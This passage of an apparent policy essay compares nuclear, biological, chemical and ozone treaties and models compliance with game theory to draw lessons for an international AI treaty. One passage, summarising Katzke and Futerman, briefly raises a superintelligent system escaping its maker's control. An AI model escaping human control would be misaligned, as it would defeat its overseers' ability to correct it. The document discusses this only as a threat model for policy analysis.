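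The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These are the five permanent members of the Security Council. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire the weapons, and in return the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined.

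Each state without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then check the state's accounts by weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and reviewing footage from cameras in the plants. They aim to detect in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In response, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear sites. Around 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary.

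If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, and no permanent member has a veto there. The agency's statute then requires the Board to report the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can withdraw technical assistance and suspend a state's membership rights, but it cannot impose trade sanctions.

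Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want institutions to have "veto power" over military uses of AI research, and they treat the agency as a model of such power over dangerous technology. This overstates what the agency can do, since it can report that uranium is missing but cannot stop a government from using it.

A majority on the Board can report a country to the Security Council even if a permanent member objects, but the report may achieve little, as happened with Syria. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. In June 2011 the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Council. Russia and China voted against. The Council discussed the report but took no action.

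A state can also withdraw under Article X of the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are. The notice period gives the Council time to respond, but the treaty does not require anyone to approve the explanation.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council did not rule on this claim, and it imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.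 By then North Korea had used a reactor and plutonium that it had acquired while a party to the treaty.

### What the treaty can take credit for

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states. The others are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea.

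Some states have given up nuclear weapons or their efforts to build them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined after the Soviet Union collapsed and transferred the warheads on their territory to Russia. Sweden and Switzerland had studied or worked on a bomb but decided against it. Libya, which had violated the treaty while a party to it, gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain.

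Some of this restraint had causes other than the treaty. Most parties never had the money or a strong reason to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. Germany and Japan have had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, to stop secret nuclear work. Argentina and Brazil had ended their nuclear rivalry and set up a joint inspection agency before either joined the treaty.

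It is fairer to credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with making restraint safer. A government that wanted to avoid an arms race with its neighbour no longer had to rely on the neighbour's word. The treaty also gave governments legal grounds to put pressure on states such as Libya and North Korea, which would otherwise have been free to build nuclear weapons. It has been much less successful in getting the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm.

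An AI treaty could offer the same kind of bargain, giving countries that accept inspections access to advanced chips and models. This would work better in one respect than it did with reactors, because a supplier can immediately cut off access to a model on its own servers, while North Korea kept its reactor. The treaty could also copy the Board's majority voting, which doesn't depend on anything specific to uranium.

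Accounting for nuclear material is harder to apply to AI. Plutonium is scarce, inspectors can weigh it, and a thief who takes some leaves less behind, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Computer chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium, since factories can number them and inspectors can count them. But the danger associated with a given number of chips changes, while eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that better training methods would soon make any fixed computing threshold out of date, and suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly.

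The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules on compulsory inspection would also exempt the wrong countries if applied to AI. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. An AI treaty with the same exemption would send inspectors to data centres in Brazil but not to the American and Chinese laboratories most likely to build a dangerous system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. An AI treaty would need a stricter rule, because a state could finish a large training run in that time and keep the model after withdrawing.

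### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It relies on the Security Council even more heavily because it has no inspectors. Its negotiators left out verification because small laboratories can grow dangerous microbes with ordinary equipment and most armies did not think the weapons very useful.

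The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not establish the truth until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and companies. American AI companies could make the same arguments against inspections of their laboratories.

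After about 20 years of deadlock, the 184 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in December 2022 to set up a working group to study, among other things, what a verification mechanism might look like (Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Einigung auf Expertengruppe zur Stärkung der Biowaffenkonvention*). The group could not adopt a final report in December 2025, and its February 2026 session made "modest progress", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Its second-to-last session, in August, also ended with only a procedural report (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

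A party that suspects another of breaking the convention can first ask for consultations under Article V. If these fail, Article VI lets it complain to the Security Council, with all the evidence it has. All parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But a permanent member can veto the decision to investigate, even when it is the one accused.

### Russia's complaint

Russia was the first state to use Article VI. Soon after invading Ukraine in 2022, it alleged that the United States was financing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied this, and the UN's disarmament office said repeatedly that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. After a consultation meeting in September failed to satisfy Russia, it complained to the Council on 24 October and attached a draft resolution.

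The draft would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, including both Russia and the United States, to investigate and report by 30 November. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) says that some members wanted the text to spell out the commission's mandate and methods, because it would set a precedent, but Russia put the draft to a vote unchanged.

On 2 November China and Russia voted in favour. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. The three negative votes did not count as vetoes, because the draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed.

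The members that abstained gave several reasons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). Mexico said that Russia had not provided the evidence that Article VI requires and that four weeks was too short for an investigation. Norway objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Brazil and India called for a binding verification protocol.

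On the evidence, the Council was right to reject the complaint, but it did so by a political vote, without an independent inspection of the laboratories. Even if Russia had presented a strong case and won over the ten elected members, the United States could have vetoed the investigation. A convention with its own inspectors could have sent them to Ukraine in March and published their findings.

The duty to cooperate with an investigation is worth copying in an AI treaty, but the Security Council should not decide whether to start one. The UN already has a partial model. Since the 1980s, the secretary-general has been able to investigate when any member reports the use of chemical or biological weapons, without waiting for a Council vote. The General Assembly could ask for a similar procedure for serious AI incidents, with a list of experts ready to travel. The experts would still need the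 host government's permission to enter a laboratory.

AI shares some of the features that make biological weapons difficult to verify. The same knowledge can be used for medicine or for attack, and a finished model, like a microbe, is easy to copy and hide. But training a frontier model now takes large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Verification is therefore more likely to work before a model exists than after someone has copied it, and it will become harder if training becomes cheaper.

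### Chemical inspections and votes without a veto

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectors and voting rules. Its 193 parties must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. They also let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's agency in The Hague, into private factories that make or use certain chemicals. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that parties had declared.

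The convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them, with the strictest controls on nerve agents and other chemicals that have few peaceful uses. Its ban covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, that someone makes or keeps for a purpose the treaty does not permit, so it also applies to poisons invented after 1997. An AI treaty could likewise combine adjustable technical thresholds with a general ban on certain purposes, such as designing a pathogen for use as a weapon.

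Any party can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The agency's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. By contrast, a state that wants the Security Council to begin an investigation needs nine votes and no veto.

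No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how a powerful state would react to one. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention does not. Governments may also fear that if they request an inspection, the other state will retaliate by demanding to see their own secret sites.

The executive council needs the votes of two-thirds of its members for other decisions of substance. The yearly conference of all parties tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by two-thirds of those voting. No state has a veto in either body, and permanent members of the Security Council can lose their seats on the executive council, as Russia did in 2023. The conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty and recommend collective measures. In especially grave cases it must bring the matter to the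 General Assembly and the Security Council, and again only the Security Council can order sanctions.

These voting rules would work just as well for AI, but the inspection methods would need more changes. During a challenge inspection, the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment and logging off its computers. That makes little difference to someone testing the soil for nerve agent, but an AI inspector would learn almost nothing from a data centre whose computers were logged off. Companies would have to let inspectors check how their chips had been used without revealing how their models work.

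The United States and Russia accepted a chemical weapons treaty without a veto partly because they no longer thought they needed the weapons. They had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and modern armies can protect themselves fairly well against gas. Neither the United States nor China regards advanced AI as a weapon it can do without, so both have far more reason to demand a veto over any AI agency.

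### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN experts confirmed the use of sarin, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible. The United States threatened to bomb Syrian government forces. Russia, Syria's ally, then negotiated a deal with the Americans under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stockpile.

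The executive council in The Hague adopted the plan on 27 September, and the Security Council made it binding the same day in Resolution 2118. The Security Council said in the resolution that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. It would still have to vote on any such measures, and Russia could veto them.

At first the deal worked well. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared, and an American ship destroyed the most dangerous of them at sea. But inspectors came to doubt that the declaration was complete, and reports of attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, continued. A fact-finding mission from The Hague could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them.

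In August 2015 the Security Council therefore set up a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to name the perpetrators. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the early findings. That autumn the investigators were about to report on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April.

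| Date | Who voted | Proposal | In favour–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint investigation by a year | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by a year | 11–2–2 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend it by 30 days | 12–2–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| 10 April 2018 | Security Council | Create a new investigation | 12–2–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
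| 27 June 2018 | Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Let their own organisation name perpetrators | 82–24 | Adopted |

Before the first of these votes, Russia proposed adjourning the meeting, but the motion failed, according to UN News' *Security Council fails to extend mandate of panel*. Russia said the Council should read the report on Khan Shaykhun before deciding whether to keep the investigators. The report came out two days after the veto and held the Syrian government responsible. Russia called the report's methods unprofessional, and the investigators' mandate expired in November.

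The United Kingdom then took the question to the parties to the convention, partly because it blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. Britain and its allies called a special session of the conference in The Hague, where a decision needed only a two-thirds majority of those voting. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, but it lost the vote.

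The vote set up a standing team of investigators that did not need the Security Council to renew its mandate. By early 2024 the team had found the Syrian air force responsible for five attacks and Islamic State for one. It also passes evidence to the body that the General Assembly created in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for prosecutors. In April 2021 the parties relied on the team's first findings when they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

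Even after the vote, the Security Council never imposed sanctions or the other measures it had threatened in 2013. The team could not arrest anyone, and Syria refused to let it in. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new government invited the organisation's experts back, and they began planning visits to more than 100 sites that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad had declared.

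An AI agency should have the same power to extend its inspectors' tasks by a two-thirds vote, because its founders will not foresee every kind of incident. The investigators of the Khan Shaykhun attack could test soil and blood samples without entering a government laboratory, and could link the sarin to Syria's stockpile through traces of the chemicals used to make it. After an AI incident, however, the best evidence would usually be logs on a company's own servers. These may show exactly what an AI agent did, but the company can delete them, so an AI treaty would have to require developers to keep such logs and store copies outside their control.

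### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that a majority of states can adopt a weapons ban without the leading powers. Governments tired of waiting for disarmament took the matter to the General Assembly. In December 2016 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate a ban, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

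None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On the day of the vote to adopt it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join, and they rejected any claim that the treaty reflected customary law. It took effect in January 2021 and now has more than 70 parties, which have promised never to develop, possess, use or host nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

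Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make the weapons less respectable, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that produce them. The ban has shown little sign so far of changing any nuclear-armed state's policy, but it has shown that a determined majority can write a complete treaty within a year, while talks that require consensus can last more than a decade.

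The states that want limits on autonomous weapons could take the same route. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is more than enough to hold a conference with majority voting, although Russia and the United States might well stay away.

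A majority treaty on advanced AI also could not bind the United States or China without their consent. But its parties could require independent testing for access to their markets, which would give them some leverage that opponents of nuclear weapons lack. Nuclear powers don't sell bombs to the countries that have banned them, so they lose no customers by staying outside the ban.

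## How treaties are kept when nobody can compel the strongest parties

The Security Council cannot punish the United States or China for breaking a treaty, because each can veto sanctions against itself. Both still keep many agreements, since they would lose something by breaking them. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa describe a similar problem in environmental policy, where no central authority can enforce decisions in every country concerned. Scholars call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it because that party would lose more than it gained from a breach.

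### When a breach costs more than it gains

Let G be what a government would gain from a breach, L the loss the other parties would impose if they found out, and p the chance that they would find out. The government's expected loss is p times L, so it does better by complying if

> pL > G

A government might, for example, think that a secret training run banned by an AI treaty would be worth $30 billion to it. If the other parties detected the run, they would withhold chips and market access worth $200 billion. The government has 50 data centres large enough for the run, and inspectors visit ten of them at random while it is under way. If a visit to the right site always reveals the run, the chance of detection, p, is 20% and the expected loss is $40 billion, so the government should comply. With only five visits, the expected loss falls to $20 billion, which is less than the run is worth,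 so the government would expect to gain by cheating.

More inspections help only if the other parties are willing to act on the results. If they would impose a loss of just $25 billion, this government would cheat even knowing it would be caught. A great power can often count on a mild response because its partners need its market or its protection.

Inspectors can make the most of a few visits by keeping them unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a mathematical study of inspectors with limited resources, finds that an inspector who commits in advance to a random plan can get the inspected party to comply for as long as inspections remain. A treaty should therefore keep a host government from knowing when inspectors have used up their visits for the year.

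### Agreements that repeat

Two rivals that limit their weapons or their AI face the same choice year after year, and each can answer a breach by dropping its own restraint. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a party receives one of four payoffs:

- T, the temptation, if it breaches while the other complies
- R, the reward, if both comply
- P, the punishment, if both breach
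- S, the sucker's payoff, if it complies while the other breaches

Each party gains most by breaching while the other complies, less when both comply, less still when both breach, and least by complying while the other breaches. In a single round, each party does better by breaching, whatever the other does, so both breach although both would prefer mutual compliance.

Repetition can change this. Assume that after one breach the other party never complies again. A party that always complies gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that breaches gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Here δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the agreement will last. Complying is at least as good as breaching if

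> δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, complying is at least as good as breaching only if δ is at least 0.5. A patient government with a δ of 0.9 would get 30 by complying and 14 by breaching. One with a δ of 0.4 would get 5 by complying and about 5.7 by breaching, so it would breach.

Slow detection makes the condition stricter. If the cheating government collects T for two rounds before anyone responds, the required δ in this example rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. With five rounds, it rises to about 0.87, so only a very patient government would comply.

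### When the first breach may be the last

Both conditions assume that the injured party can still hurt the violator after a breach. Superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, might change that. If it gave one state a decisive and irreversible lead, that state could ignore sanctions or disable its rival's weapons, and other states would have no later chance to punish it.

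Detection would then matter only if it came before the breach succeeded. A state caught in time would lose the lead as well as pay the penalty, so complying is the better choice if pL is greater than (1 − p)G. If the lead (G) is worth $1,000 billion and the penalty (L) is still $200 billion, the other parties would need a better than 83% chance (p) of stopping the project in time. A treaty therefore needs early detection, a quick response and a long delay between the start of a breach and its success.

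Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how that delay might shrink. Two countries pause their most advanced AI development, and the one that is six months behind considers continuing in secret. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because 81% of its progress initially comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret effort begun two years into the pause would take only 5.74 months.

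A shorter delay requires more monitoring to deter a breach, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, the pause reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. More evenly matched rivals would have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterrence would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

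The exact months deserve little weight, since Gan takes several inputs from another group's scenario and assumes how much each country values cooperation. Gan also leaves out the harm from any secrets inspectors might learn. The direction of the effect is easier to believe. A treaty that pauses training but lets chip stocks grow would need inspections that get stricter every year, so its drafters should either limit chips too or schedule the extra inspections from the start.

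### Whether racing pays at all

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing against a rival that holds back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds this in by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's. By this definition, a state that pauses alone to make its AI safer becomes less secure, so both rivals cut safety to the minimum. The definition leaves out disasters caused by the state's own AI, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and badly aligned AI a later one.

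Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of those who want the United States to race, but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, racing endangers the racer in three ways:

1. A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, which could lead to nuclear war.
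2. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be equally dangerous to its maker if it escaped control. The very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to develop safeguards.
3. The company or officials in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home as well as abroad, so an American victory could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, but their explanation makes the order clear.) The earlier formula then gives a threshold of (2 − 10)/(2 − 1) = −8. Every δ exceeds this, so a state that trusts its rival needs no threat of future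 punishment to comply.

Restraint does need some trust. If c is the chance that the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 10c from restraint and 1 + c from racing. Restraint is better if c is greater than one ninth, or about 11%, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But this threshold depends on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

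| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| What a state gets by racing alone | An advantage it can use safely | An advantage outweighed by the risk of war, loss of control or a coup |
| Best response if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back |
| Best response if the rival races | Race | Race |
| Main purpose of inspections | To catch cheats so that others can punish them | To reassure each side that the other is holding back |

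Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that would race to build superintelligence despite seeing the danger. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. An agreement that cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5% would reverse that decision.

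The trust model is the more convincing one for a system that could overpower national armies, because a government that fears such a system in a rival's hands has little reason to assume it could control its own. The model fits the next commercial release much less well, since the developer expects large profits and a manageable risk. Yet superintelligence may arrive through many such releases. The American government told the Security Council in September 2026 that it saw no reason to pause, so it evidently does not believe the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table.

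Inspections can also fail because they reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would defeat a treaty on AI in general, since the same systems have civilian and military uses. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone, because building it would require huge, visible data centres separate from ordinary business. That separation is doubtful, because the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI products to the public.

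### What 224 studies found

The models show when a government should comply, but not how often treaties work. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (PNAS, 2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched for every study that had measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies. Of these, 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined in a meta-analysis. Those 82 studies provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

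The original studies measured different things, such as trade flows and child labour, so Hoffman and colleagues converted the results to a common statistical scale. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have less effect, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

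Trade rules are easier to uphold because they involve an exchange. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization trade concessions and can bring claims against members that break their promises. A government that tortures prisoners takes nothing comparable from the other parties to a human rights treaty, so those parties have less reason to respond. Offering chips and models in return for inspections would create a similar exchange in an AI treaty.

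The study is weaker evidence about any single treaty than its title suggests. Its meta-analysis covered 53 treaties, and the figure of 250,000 often cited with it is an estimate of how many exist. An average can hide individual successes, and a treaty may prevent things that are hard to count, such as the building of new weapons. The study also excludes treaties between two countries, such as the main nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia.

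The effect of a treaty is also hard to measure because governments choose which treaties to join. The political scientist Henry Farrell describes research finding that states with worse human rights records were more likely to join human rights treaties. Simply comparing members with non-members could therefore make a treaty look harmful when it was not. Once the researchers allowed for this, the treaties on torture and civil rights still appeared to have no effect, but the convention against discrimination towards women had a substantial one.

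The enforcement finding could have the opposite problem, since governments that already intend to comply have less reason to object to penalties. Poirier and Hoffman want broader and better evidence. Even so, their results are discouraging for a framework like the one proposed at Bridgetown, which relies on reports and shared evaluations.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known exception among environmental treaties. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The chemicals included the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has joined, and no state left during the protocol's first 35 years.

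Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States, the largest producer, whatever other countries did. Its environmental agency estimated in the 1980s that the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if the country acted alone. Chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes. The main danger was that factories would move to countries outside the agreement and export from there.

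The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and later had to stop exporting to them. They also banned imports of certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by proving that it followed the same rules. Staying out therefore cost more with each country that joined. If a country earned $10 million a year from making CFCs and lost $2 million a year in exports for each large trading partner that joined, it would be better off joining once six of them had.

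Poorer countries also objected because rich countries had caused most of the damage. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for new equipment and training. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had insisted on financial help. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol handle breaches through a committee of ten states. A government that cannot meet a deadline can report itself, and the committee usually recommends a plan and funding to carry it out, with suspension of treaty rights as a last resort. In 1995 Russia said that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. Despite Russia's objections, the other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals and linked financial aid to its progress. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia could have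 vetoed such measures there, but under the treaty it had no veto, and it ended production in 2000.

The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org. In a UN-backed assessment in 2022, scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

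Scientists can also check compliance without entering a factory, because the chemicals show up in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Finding the source took more than five years. That delay was acceptable because the ozone layer could still recover, but on Gan's assumptions a secret AI project would have finished long before then.

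### Missiles, inspectors and an expiry date

The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia had no trade limits or fund. The main penalty for cheating was that the other side could build more weapons. p was high because each side could see many of the other's missile sites by satellite, and L was high because both feared a renewed arms race.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country. The treaty provided for 13 years of inspections, which ended in 2001.

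From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it. The United States had apparently detected a real violation, but years of complaints did not change Russia's behaviour. The American government also wanted missiles of this range to counter China, which the treaty did not bind. In February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

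New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they regularly exchanged data on their forces. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. It stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own.

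New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with "only one nuclear power" was no longer appropriate (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Russia answered that any wider deal should cover Britain and France.

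The two governments agreed that week that new talks were needed, and *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But in late September the Kremlin was still complaining that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no time frame and made no commitment to limit their arsenals (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*).

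### Why the ozone treaty lasted longer

| | Montreal Protocol | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Every UN member | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | United States and Russia |
| Ways to detect a breach | Production and trade reports, air samples | Satellites, inspections until 2001 | Satellites, inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 |
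| Main cost of a breach | Trade limits, loss of funding or treaty rights | The other side builds the missiles too | The other side expands its forces too |
| Notice required to leave | One year | Six months | Three months |
| Outcome | In force since 1989 | Ended in 2019 | Expired in 2026 |

None of these treaties needed a Security Council vote, because the parties could impose the main penalties themselves. National customs officers could turn away CFCs, and an American president could order more missiles.

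The number of parties explains much of why some treaties last longer than others. If one country leaves the Montreal Protocol, the others still benefit from keeping it and can restrict trade with the country that left. When one side leaves a treaty between two rivals, the other has no reason to stay bound. The only serious penalty either side could impose under the nuclear treaties was therefore to abandon the limits the treaties set.

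However, wide membership alone does not always keep a powerful country in a treaty. The Paris Agreement on climate change has nearly universal membership, but the United States left it in January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records. The agreement imposes no trade limits on outsiders, so the United States gave up little by leaving.

The Montreal Protocol was also easier to adapt than New START. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already listed by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the change binds every party. No country has a veto, although in practice the parties have reached agreement without voting. New START had a fixed end date and no way to bring in China. By 2026, China's growing arsenal had made the limits less attractive to the American government, and the war in Ukraine had destroyed most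 of the trust that inspections needed.

Withdrawal rules probably mattered less. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that long notice periods may reduce the incentive to free-ride, or enjoy a treaty's benefits without sharing its burdens. A year's notice might have given diplomats more time to save the INF Treaty, but the two governments had already argued about the missile for five years.

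The nuclear treaties still achieved a great deal before they ended. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for about three decades, and Russia promised to respect New START's limits even after suspending its participation. Russia gave up little with that promise, because a few more warheads add little to a large arsenal, but a state that agrees to limit its AI may always be giving up further gains.

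An agreement between the United States and China alone would have the same weakness as New START, because either could end it by leaving. A wider treaty could use market access as leverage, as Macron has suggested, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade limits. This would work best if the European Union, Japan and India joined, since a developer could more easily give up one small market than all of them. However, chemical companies under the Montreal Protocol could stay in business by replacing CFCs with another product. AI developers would accept limits much more readily if they could likewise sell safer systems to the same customers, but nobody yet knows whether those systems would be as useful as the ones they replaced.

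## Proposed AI treaties and how they deal with the great powers

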